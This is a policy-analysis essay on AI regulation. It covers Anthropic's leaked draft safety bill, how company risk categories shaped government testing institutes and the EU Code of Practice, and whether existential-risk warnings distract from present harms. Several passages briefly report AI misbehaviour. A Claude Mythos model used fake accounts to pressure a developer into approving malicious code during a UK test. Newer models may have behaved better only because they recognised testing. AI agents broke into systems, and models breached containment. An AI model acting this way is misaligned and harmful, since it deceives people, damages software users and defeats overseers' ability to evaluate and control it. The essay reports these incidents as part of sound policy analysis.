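On 16 October, Politico published the text of a draft bill that Anthropic had quietly shown to members of Congress, according to three people with knowledge of the effort. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes the report in detail. Under the draft, the government could block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model evading its developer's controls.

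Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine a developer and its frontier models. The developer could pay them, as long as the payment did not depend on the results. Evaluators who found an imminent risk of one of the listed kinds would have to tell the department within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. The department could then ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to suspend the model. No other federal "department, agency, or officer" could suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use.

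The draft would also override state laws on public disclosure of AI risks, third-party evaluation and reporting of critical incidents. In return, developers would take on similar federal duties. They would have to write safety frameworks, publish reports on new models, protect whistleblowers and report critical incidents to the Commerce Department. Laws on child safety and civil rights would stay in force (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

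Anthropic confirmed that the draft was genuine and described it as the proposals in its June framework, written as a bill. But the draft gave narrower grounds for blocking a model than the framework did. It replaced the framework's "significant" risk with an imminent risk of a minimum size. It also no longer allowed a model to be suspended for AI-accelerated AI development, one of the framework's four catastrophic risks, though other provisions addressed it.

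Over the summer, the administration had acted without such a procedure when it imposed export controls that shut down two of Anthropic's most advanced models, after what Politico called "a whirlwind series of phone calls". A rule that only a judge could suspend a model would have protected Anthropic and every other developer from similar shutdowns.

### Publishing a plan and stopping a model

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, defended the draft bill's thresholds by pointing out that they came directly from California law (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). Cimino is right about the numbers, but the draft would use them to determine whether the government could act, while California's SB 53 uses them to determine what a developer has to write about.

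Under SB 53, a company's revenue and the computing power it uses determine whether it must publish a framework, and no one has to prove that its model is dangerous. The casualty threshold only determines which risks the framework must cover. A test of whether a model can help someone grow a virus would be the same with a threshold of 50 deaths or 100, because it measures the model's skill. If the legislature set the threshold somewhat too high, developers would still run most of the same tests.

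To stop a model, by contrast, officials would have to persuade a judge that this particular model could soon cause harm of that size. Even if they were certain that an attack would injure 40 people, they could not block the model on that ground. For larger harms, the requirement that harm be "imminent" matters more than the figures. California's definition requires a "foreseeable and material" risk, which can be years away.

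An example with invented figures shows how much the meaning of "imminent" could matter. Suppose suspending a model for three months would cost its developer and users $200 million and prevent an attack that would cost $10 billion. The suspension is worthwhile if the chance of the attack during those months is above 2%, since 2% of $10 billion is $200 million. If a judge took "imminent" to mean more likely than not, the government could not suspend the model until the chance passed 50%, when the expected loss would be $5 billion, 25 times the cost of the suspension.

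A government has good reason to require stronger evidence before stopping a model than before requiring a report, because a needless suspension can ruin a company and a needless report only wastes some staff time. An official who dislikes a company could also always claim a 3% chance of disaster to justify a suspension. These are reasons to have a judge check the evidence, but they don't by themselves justify requiring the danger to be imminent. A legislature could also let the government suspend a model for a week on weaker evidence and require stronger evidence for anything longer.

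### The objections and Anthropic's reply

Safety advocates criticized Anthropic's draft bill within days. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, finds it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Under the draft, evaluators could certify themselves, without a licence or any official standard. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expected auditors to compete by offering "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point".

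Other objections concerned the court. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to the Commerce Department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how a suspension would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, one of the groups behind SB 53, noted that the draft did not tell the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model on the market. He also thought the draft would probably make it harder to get a court order against a frontier model than under existing law, because it would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending models over catastrophic risks.

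Of Hashim's objections, the most important for official risk definitions is that the draft would have made them hard to change. It would have given the Commerce Department no power to set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, and it would have stopped states from experimenting with their own definitions. Only Congress could then have corrected a badly chosen threshold. Hashim does consider the draft's provisions on companies' security and on models that escape containment better than the FRONTIER Act's.

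Cimino replied that the draft translated existing proposals, which Anthropic had shared with a few congressional offices that wanted to see them as a bill. He compared the blocking procedure to urgent action against workplace or chemical hazards. Mowshowitz objected that under the workplace safety law a court can issue a temporary order without first notifying the employer, and that a mistake with frontier AI might be impossible to undo. Cimino also said that the draft would not replace export controls or other national security powers. This appears to conflict with the draft's ban on suspensions by any other agency, unless a court decided that shutting a model down through export controls was not a suspension.

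In his December post, Amodei made a more general argument for using courts. He wrote that an agency that can block any model without explaining itself may become careless and approve too much, while one that has to justify each decision to a judge tends to be more rigorous. He also asked advocates not to attribute every such disagreement to Anthropic's commercial interests, saying that the company's experience of training and releasing models helps it foresee how a law would work in practice. His argument about agencies is plausible, but it supports court review in general and doesn't explain why the judge should have to weigh the developer's losses or why the evaluators should need no licence.

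The episode supports parts of both main views of regulatory dialogue. Congressional offices asked Anthropic for legislative text because the company had worked out a detailed proposal, the kind of help defenders of dialogue have in mind. Anthropic's text narrowed the power to block models in ways that suited the company, as critics of dialogue would expect. The episode gives less support to the charge that companies want rules to burden rivals, since a company with that aim would be unlikely to make dangerous models harder to stop. Outsiders could object only because somebody gave the draft to a journalist.

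Within days of the leak, Anthropic promised changes. Cimino called the wording on state laws "not precise enough" and said a new version would make clearer that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a laboratory's ability to shut down a model. He also thought it was "probably time to re-evaluate thresholds", but did not suggest new ones. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026) reports that Amodei admitted the text on overriding state laws was too broad and that he had not read the draft himself.

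In December, Amodei was no longer sure that Anthropic would write another bill. He thought members of Congress might do better to draw on a looser framework based on the principles in his November essay, and said that federal rules should mainly be a minimum that states could exceed. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, points out that Democrats will have majorities in both houses of the Congress that meets in January 2027. Democrats had rejected some earlier proposals to override state laws because they feared weakening those in California, New York and Illinois.

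## Company risk categories in government testing and EU working groups

California's law lets developers decide which test results mean that a model could help cause a catastrophe. Government testing institutes and the EU's AI Office also have to judge such results, and they are in regular contact with companies that have their own risk categories and thresholds. If officials simply adopted the companies' categories, each one would appear in company documents before it appeared in official documents, and officials would drop a category when companies did.

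### The lists of 2023

In July 2023, the White House published one of the first lists of AI risks that both officials and companies accepted. Seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, voluntarily agreed with the Biden administration to test their models before release. The tests would cover biological, chemical and radiological weapons, cyberattacks, control of physical systems, self-replication, and societal risks such as discrimination.

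Parts of this list reached European law almost word for word. The commitments described cyber risk as the ways a system could aid "vulnerability discovery, exploitation, or operational use". The G7 countries used the same phrase that October in a code of conduct for AI developers, and EU legislators used it in Recital 110 of the AI Act. Both texts also repeat the warnings about easier weapons development and models that copy themselves. The "international approaches" in the recital therefore include a list that American officials had agreed with seven companies. The published text doesn't show who proposed each item, so the companies may have supplied the list or only accepted it.

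The best-known company safety frameworks came later, beginning in September 2023 with Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, whose safety levels were modelled on those that American laboratories use for dangerous germs. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework followed in December, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. In October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order that defined the models of greatest concern by three dangers: weapons, cyberattacks and the evasion of human control.

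| Document | Weapons | Cyber | Loss of control | Persuasion | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | Yes | Yes | Self-replication | No | Yes |
| US executive order's definition, October 2023 | Yes | Yes | Evading human control | No | No |
| OpenAI, December 2023 | Yes | Yes | Autonomy | Yes | No |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | Biological | Yes | Autonomy and automated AI research | No | No |
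| OpenAI, April 2025 | Biological and chemical | Yes | AI self-improvement | No | No |
| EU Code of Practice, July 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, as harmful manipulation | Must consider |

The White House list came two months before the first company framework, so the dates don't fit a simple account in which officials copied the frameworks. Companies do seem to have narrowed the list in their own documents. They agreed in July 2023 to test for discrimination, but left it out of the rules that tied a model's release to test results. They dealt with bias in other policies, which usually set no level at which a model was too biased to release.

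### Outside researchers and security agencies

Officials and companies may instead have both taken their categories from outside researchers and security agencies. Governments treated biological weapons as a separate category long before these companies existed, and agreed a treaty banning them in 1972. The US defence research agency DARPA held a contest in 2016 in which computers attacked and defended software without human help. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote about keeping control of an ultraintelligent machine in 1965.

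A security agency's role is unusually clear in the case of chemical weapons. Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss government's institute for nuclear, biological and chemical protection, invited a small American drug company to speak about how people might misuse its technology. To prepare, the company's researchers changed a drug-design model so that it rewarded toxicity instead of penalising it. Within six hours, the model generated 40,000 molecules that met their threshold, including the nerve agent VX. Fabio Urbina and colleagues published the result in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out.

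The division between companies and outsiders was less clear for loss of control. Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI, then founded a nonprofit whose evaluators tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and acquire resources, and later became head of AI safety at the US testing institute. Geoffrey Irving worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before joining the UK institute. *Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks*, a 2023 paper that proposed tests for cyberattack, weapons, persuasion and self-proliferation, had authors at three leading AI companies, several universities and independent research groups.

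An institute and a company that share a category may therefore both have taken it from the same small group of people. This supports the rival explanation for the risk names, most strongly for weapons and cyberattacks. It also fits Kwak's theory of cultural capture, in which officials more readily accept the views of people they know. An official who had worked at OpenAI might rank loss of control highly without any lobbying, but someone who had read Good might do the same.

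### Who sets the thresholds

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, governments explicitly left each company to set its own risk thresholds. Sixteen companies promised to define the level at which a severe risk would become intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. They were supposed to seek input from their home governments "as appropriate".

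Legislators have set their own thresholds for catastrophe rather than copying the companies'. In 2023 Anthropic gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as its example, and OpenAI adopted similar figures for "severe harm" in 2025. California's thresholds are 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. A cyberattack that destroyed $5 billion of equipment could count as a catastrophe in California but would fall far below either company's figure.

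Companies have kept much more control over how to recognise a dangerous skill. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 models uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the first, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon. It reaches the second, CB-2, if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 had reached only CB-1.

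The company can also revise these thresholds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has sections on updated thresholds for novel biological and chemical weapons and for automated AI research. Better evidence may justify such changes, but if a government used the company's thresholds, the company could change an official risk definition by editing its own policy.

The EU's Code of Practice similarly leaves developers room to define risk tiers. *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, is a template that a developer could adapt to comply with the Code and California law. It uses the Code's four mandatory risks, but a note in an earlier version explains that the Code does not prescribe the tiers within them. In METR's example, a model reaches one cyberattack tier if it can solve, with 50% reliability, hacking problems that would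 take a typical human expert eight hours.

Whether a model meets even that precise threshold depends on how a company counts refusals. In a hypothetical test, a model might solve 40 of 100 such problems, fail 30 and refuse to attempt 30.

| Treatment of refusals | Calculation | Score | Reaches 50%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 40 of 100 | 40% | No |
| Leave them out | 40 of 70 | 57% | Yes |
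| Count them as successes | 70 of 100 | 70% | Yes |

Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, points out that OpenAI counted refusals as successes when it tested GPT-6 Astra. This was the cautious choice, because it risks overstating a model's skill rather than missing a danger hidden by refusals. Martino Lena finds it defensible, but objects that OpenAI presents it as part of a technical method when it is a choice about which error to prefer. An official who saw only the final score would not know that it depended on this choice.

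### What happened when OpenAI dropped persuasion

OpenAI's 2023 framework tracked persuasion, the risk that model-generated content could convince people to change their beliefs or act on it. The company rated GPT-4o "medium" for persuasion in August 2024 and "low" in the other three categories. In April 2025, it removed persuasion from the framework and said it would address the risk through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning, and investigations of misuse.

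OpenAI removed harmful manipulation from its tracked categories between the third draft and the final version of the EU's Code, which makes the Code a useful test of whether officials follow a leading company. In this case they did not, as the drafters kept harmful manipulation on the mandatory list and widened the entry. OpenAI then signed the Code, so it now has to assess that risk in Europe. *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reports that OpenAI described in July 2026 how its safety work fits the Code.

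Google DeepMind moved in the opposite direction from OpenAI. It added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025, two months after the final Code appeared. The company said the addition came from its own research, but the timing is also consistent with influence from regulators.

The UK institute also kept studying persuasion, so it was evidently willing to spend public money on a risk that OpenAI didn't track. Its researchers worked with several universities on experiments in which almost 77,000 people discussed political issues with 19 language models. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that training methods and prompts affected persuasiveness more than personalisation or model size did, and that changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

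This case involves only one category and one company, and the EU had strong reasons of its own to keep the manipulation category, including worries about elections. It shows that officials do not automatically follow OpenAI, but they might find it harder to keep a category that every developer had dropped.

### How testing agreements work

The American institute signed its first testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. The agreements gave it access to major new models before and after release and provided for joint research. The institute would work closely with its British counterpart to give the companies feedback on possible safety improvements. The agreements were voluntary and gave neither institute the power to stop a release.

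In a typical test, the company gives government staff access to a model for a limited time, sometimes with its safeguards switched off. The staff report their findings to the company, which decides what to change. When the two institutes tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, they looked at its abilities in biology, cyberattacks, and software and AI development, and at how well its safeguards worked. They did not report tests for discrimination or fraud.

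A government testing institute can lose access to a company's models without any change in the law. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) says that Anthropic did not let the UK institute test Mythos 5.1 before its release in September 2026, the first time it had left the institute out. Later that month, Anthropic and OpenAI launched new models that the institute reportedly had not received. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cites a Politico report that the White House had asked the two companies to wait until American authorities had tested the models. A senior US official said this was the policy for every new frontier model because "they're American companies".

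In the second case, a government apparently caused the loss of access. Whatever the cause, the UK institute can't count on seeing a new model before the public does. The European Commission has been in a stronger position since 2 August 2026, when its power to demand access took effect.

Outsiders usually see less than the institutes do. Announcements describe the agreements in general terms, and the institutes have reason to withhold results that could help an attacker. When the UK institute published early results in May 2024, it called the five models Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow. It now names models but still has to decide which details are safe to publish.

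For comparison, the private evaluator METR (2026) had an unpaid agreement with Anthropic to assess how well Mythos 5.1 could do AI research. METR had ten business days of access and ran a few tests of its own, but relied mainly on information from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, and an interview with an employee. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. METR discloses all this at the start, so readers can take it into account.

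Government testers can disagree with a company even when they depend on it for access. During a UK test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer into approving malicious code. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the UK institute and the company agreed that this model was the most aggressive one tested. They disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised that they were being tested. If the models recognised the test, good results would be much weaker evidence about the risk of loss of control.

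### New names and new remits

Both institutes changed their names in 2025. The UK's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The government also announced a new team to study criminal misuse with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing.

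In June, the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. CAISI would study "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and look for hidden dangers in foreign models. It would also be the industry's main federal contact for testing and represent American interests against "burdensome" foreign regulation.

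Like the companies' frameworks, the new remits prioritize weapons and cyberattacks over discrimination, but there is little evidence that companies asked for the changes. The Trump administration had opposed work on bias and misinformation from the start, and it removed the word "safety" without needing a company to suggest it. The British government announced a partnership with Anthropic on public services on the same day it announced the new name, which shows that the two were close but not that Anthropic had influenced the remit.

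Some of the details in the government lists also differ from what companies were tracking. The British government named fraud and child sexual abuse, which were not categories in the main company frameworks. The American examples left out loss of control, although OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all had thresholds for some form of autonomy or automated AI research. If the companies had written the American remit, they would probably have included loss of control.

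Political control over the US centre has since become more direct. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #83*, 2026). *AP sources* (PBS News, 2026) reports that a White House office recently asked the centre's officials to report to it informally, which raised concerns about their independence.

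Incidents have also influenced what governments test. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced models' hacking abilities in August 2026, weeks after AI agents had broken into companies' systems. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reports that the administration and companies were working on safety measures in secret, while legislators criticised the strategy as "ad-hoc". In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the government still hadn't published the framework. Outsiders therefore couldn't check how it defined a dangerous level of hacking skill or whose definition it used.

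Officials took up loss of control again that autumn. On 29 September, six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. The companies agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December and to have standards for controlling models in January, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). In November, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed a French declaration that promised ways to shut models down. The French safety group CeSIA said the declaration lacked enforcement power, according to *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

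### A public test and a company's rating

On 1 December 2026, the UK institute published the results of Zero Energy, its hardest cyberattack test so far. The test is a simulated company network with stronger security than the institute's earlier ones and no planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke into it without human help in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The institute concluded that the result supports OpenAI's own "Critical" cyber rating for both models.

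Critical is the highest level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. In the April 2025 version, a model reaches it for cybersecurity if it can independently find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal. The institute's test comes close to the second condition, since the models had to work out their own route through a protected network.

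The institute built its harder networks in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), a British security agency with its own knowledge of real attacks, and OpenAI did not set the difficulty of the test. This supports the rival explanation that agencies supply the substance of a category. But the institute then compared the result with a level OpenAI had defined. Britain has no legal threshold for dangerous hacking skill, so the institute had no official one to use.

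A shared rating is useful because it shows readers that a public body has checked a company's statement about its own product, and in this case the rating was unflattering. The disadvantage is that the public is given OpenAI's measure of how dangerous the models are. If OpenAI raised its threshold for Critical next year, the same test result might no longer support the rating, even though the models would be just as good at breaking into networks.

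The institute could avoid this by reporting results on its own scale, alongside the company's rating. It already publishes much of what such a scale would need, including the network's defences and the number of successful runs. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, and that the NCSC told organisations to reassess their resilience now. The NCSC could give that advice without deciding what counts as Critical.

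The test has limits whichever of the two scales is used. The models' cyber safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models some extra access at the start. All three models in the published comparison came from OpenAI, though the institute expects to test other companies' models.

### The EU's Signatory Taskforce

In the EU, the names of the four mandatory risks are fixed until someone revises the Code, but signatories and officials are still working out how to apply them. Since January 2026 they have done part of this work in the Signatory Taskforce, which the AI Office chairs.

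Only signatories of the Code can join the task force, and most have. MLex's *AI model developers see EU launch task force* names OpenAI, Google and Microsoft among the members. The European Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, while xAI signed only the safety chapter. That chapter probably doesn't apply to many of the signatories, which are smaller developers, so discussions of systemic risk directly concern only a few members.

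Under the taskforce's rules, described in Werner's *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce to Guide Compliance* (2026), the AI Office must call a meeting at least once a year and can call more, including at members' request. Members exchange views on how to apply the Code, discuss new research, and may comment on the Office's draft guidance, though this does not replace public consultation. The taskforce may also collect views from third parties. Civil society groups thus have no seat of their own, whereas Ayres and Braithwaite would give one to a public-interest group.

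The AI Office has called meetings far more often than the minimum, with four by mid-July. In March, signatories discussed which scenarios to use as concrete examples of harmful manipulation. The Code's wording covers very different events, so the choice of scenario largely determines what a provider measures.

Suppose that in a test, one conversation with a model changes the voting intention of 2 people in 100. If the scenario is a campaign that reaches 5 million voters, the model could change 100,000 votes, enough to decide a close election. If the scenario is an attempt to influence one finance minister, the same result suggests only a 2% chance of success. If the scenario is a companion chatbot that gains someone's trust over a year, a test of single conversations provides very little evidence of how much the chatbot could influence that person.

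A company that wanted light obligations would prefer manipulation scenarios that are easy to test and in which its model is bad at manipulating people. Officials can't easily choose better scenarios without the companies' help, because the companies can see how people try to manipulate others with their models. Both main views of regulatory dialogue therefore apply here, and telling them apart would require knowing which company proposed which scenario.

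In July, the taskforce turned to monitoring after release and to "marginal-risk" clauses. Companies include these clauses in their safety frameworks so that they can change their approach when a competitor releases a potentially unsafe model. The reasoning is that a second dangerous model adds little risk if a similar one is already available. Suppose the first model creates a 5% yearly chance of a serious attack, and a second raises it to 6%. The second model might be as dangerous as the first on its own, but it would be judged only on the one percentage point it adds. If every developer reasons this way, each can lower its standards because another has already done so.

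CADE reports that the AI Office told signatories they should use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. The Office accepted an idea from company frameworks but limited its use. What counts as exceptional will affect how much risk is acceptable under the Code, even though the list of risks stays the same.

### What outsiders can see

The AI Office publishes the taskforce's rules and members, registers its meetings, and releases high-level summaries, subject to commercial confidentiality. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* gives the topics of the July meeting and the Office's position on marginal risk, but does not attribute views to any company. The drafting of the Code is easier to trace because the Commission published four versions that anyone could compare. The taskforce's discussion of a scenario may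 not produce successive drafts.

Officials also have other sources of advice. The Commission appointed the experts on the AI Act's scientific panel in their personal capacity in June 2026, and the panel met on 23 November to plan work on all four mandatory risks. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that the panel also supplied questions for the AI Office to put to OpenAI and Anthropic about recent loss-of-control incidents. The Office wanted to know about every case in which a model had breached containment and how the companies had changed their risk assessments as a result. In January 2027, it will hold a workshop on placing independent evaluators inside companies.

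The AI Office has also become more formal with providers. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, recalls a "very cooperative" approach before August 2026. The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after gaining its enforcement powers, with extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk. It can now compare what a company says in the taskforce with what it must disclose by law.

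Martino Lena argues that this access is not enough while providers still decide what is worth explaining. She wants the AI Office to maintain a public list of the judgements providers make that science alone can't settle, such as how to count refusals or when to stop testing. Providers could still make their own choices, but they would have to explain each one in a form others could compare. They might respond with standard phrases written by lawyers, and some explanations about weapons would have to stay secret. For harmful manipulation, though, a provider could usually name the scenarios it had tested and rejected without helping an attacker much.

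The Code is due for review at least every two years, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. By then, signatories will have assessed the risk of manipulation many times using scenarios they helped choose, and reviewers will probably use those assessments as evidence of how serious the risk is.

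## Whether attention to existential risk displaces present harms

On 30 May 2023, the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement saying that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the other signatories included the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as philosophers, legal scholars and economists.

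Critics have argued that warnings about human extinction from AI draw attention away from the harms AI already causes, and that this benefits AI companies. If they are right, a company could influence official definitions of risk by talking publicly about extinction, without asking officials to change them.

### The dispute in 2023

The criticism predates the statement. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two of their co-authors on "Stochastic Parrots", a well-known paper on the dangers of language models, responded on 31 March. Their *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by DAIR, traces the harms to "the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems" and calls on regulators to focus on transparency, accountability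 and exploitative labour practices.

Bender and Alex Hanna, a researcher at the same institute as Gebru, responded to the extinction statement in *Scientific American* with *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. The real harms they list include wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, housing discrimination, and wage theft by management software. They argue that companies justify their warnings with poor research that misdirects regulators to "imaginary scenarios". They also accuse the companies that made voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023 of hinting at apocalyptic threats instead of real ones. That is too harsh, since the companies had also agreed to test for discrimination. A *Nature* editorial made a similar case in June 2023, calling fearmongering about existential risk "not constructive". *Big bang, low bar* disputes the editorial.

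Two days before the British government's AI Safety Summit opened at Bletchley Park that November, more than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners sent the prime minister an open letter (quoted in Cantwell-Corn, 2023, *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”*). The signatories included Amnesty International, Mozilla and the main trade union federations of Britain and the United States. They objected to a "closed door event" that focused too much on remote risks from systems "built by the very same corporations who now seek to shape the rules". They pointed instead to people whom an algorithm had fired or a lender had judged by their postcode.

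The letter complains about both the summit's guest list and its subject. These are separate issues, because the government could have invited more unions to a summit on extinction, or mostly companies to a summit on workplace software. The complaint about the subject had some basis. Three of the summit's four round tables on risk dealt with matters close to existential risk, and the fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness. The government had said beforehand that it did not mean to play down bias or misinformation, but thought other international talks and national policy could handle them better.

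People who warn of extinction usually answer that governments can deal with both kinds of risk. The letter's signatories partly agreed, writing that tackling present harms would "lay the foundations for managing future risks". Those who warn of extinction also often answer that many of them have nothing to sell. Hinton, for example, left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI.

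Independence is sometimes a matter of degree. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* reports that the Future of Life Institute's largest listed donor in 2021 was Elon Musk's foundation, giving about €3.5 million. Musk had co-founded OpenAI. Even an entirely independent scientist can be useful to a company, as the sincere Baptists were to the bootleggers in Yandle's theory.

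### The argument step by step

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, turn the critics' case into explicit premises. Talk of existential risk supposedly has four effects:

- Hype about AI and investment in it increase.
- Technology executives dominate the policy debate and argue for self-regulation.
- Companies turn public discussion towards the future.
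- Politicians write proposals about AI systems that do not exist yet.

A further premise is that these effects distract people from present harms. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it has happened, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone. They conclude that the argument is largely unsupported. The success of ChatGPT, for example, is a simpler explanation for the investment boom. Executives have also dominated policy debates in other industries, such as tobacco and energy, usually by playing risks down.

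They concede that some trade-offs are real. Someone worried about bias might want companies to clean their training data first, but someone worried about a rogue superintelligence might consider that useless.

One of the researchers, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute. Some of the researchers' evidence only weakly supports their conclusion. To show that politicians had not become fixated on the future, they note that California's governor signed laws on deepfakes and vetoed SB 1047. But a year later he signed SB 53, which addresses catastrophic risk. They also cite Google's chief executive, who called biased pictures from the company's image generator "unacceptable". He was responding to a public scandal, so his comment is weak evidence of which risks Google raises with officials when it can choose the subject.

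A larger difficulty is that "distraction" can mean several things. The public might worry less about present harms, officials might do less about them, or researchers might lose the money to study them. Any of these could happen without the others.

### Public concern

The best evidence on public concern comes from three survey experiments with 10,800 participants, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). The participants were recruited in 2024, with 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They came from an online panel, balanced for gender and political ideology, and nobody took part twice.

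Participants in the main groups read five headlines with short introductions, which covered existential risks for one group, present harms for another and benefits for a third. A control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ between groups in content but not in tone. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how large the impact would be.

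Headlines about existential risk made people take that risk more seriously, raising their ratings of AI's capability to cause it by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in Study 1 and 0.25 in Study 3. The table shows how the same headlines affected ratings of present harms. Those ratings would have fallen if the headlines had distracted people from present harms.

| What participants rated about present harms | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted P-value |
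|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually look for one below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many, three or four p-values would fall below 0.05 by chance alone, so they adjusted the values to account for this.

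Six of the seven changes in the table are increases, although only the first is statistically clear. The seventh is a drop of 0.42 in Study 2, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance and is the only sign of distraction in the table. Study 3 was larger and did not reproduce the drop. Its unadjusted P-value of 0.45 implies that the true change was probably between about −0.2 and +0.4, a range that includes a small drop but not one of 0.42.

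In every group of Study 3, participants thought that AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones and that present harms were more likely. They rated the potential impact of the two about equally.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found a similar preference. Concern rose when the messages were about jobs, relationships and mental health, and the researchers argue that campaigns about extinction have not produced lasting public action. If that is right, campaigners who fear extinction have a practical reason to talk about present harms.

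*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a forum post, takes the Hoes and Gilardi result to mean that the claim of distraction "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful in a University of Zurich summary, saying that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

The experiments can't settle whether attention to existential risk displaces concern about present harms. Participants read five headlines in a single survey, whereas the public has now heard warnings of extinction for years. The questionnaire also asked everyone about present harms, which reminded them of the subject the headlines were supposed to distract them from. And participants could rate both dangers nine out of ten, without having to choose between them.

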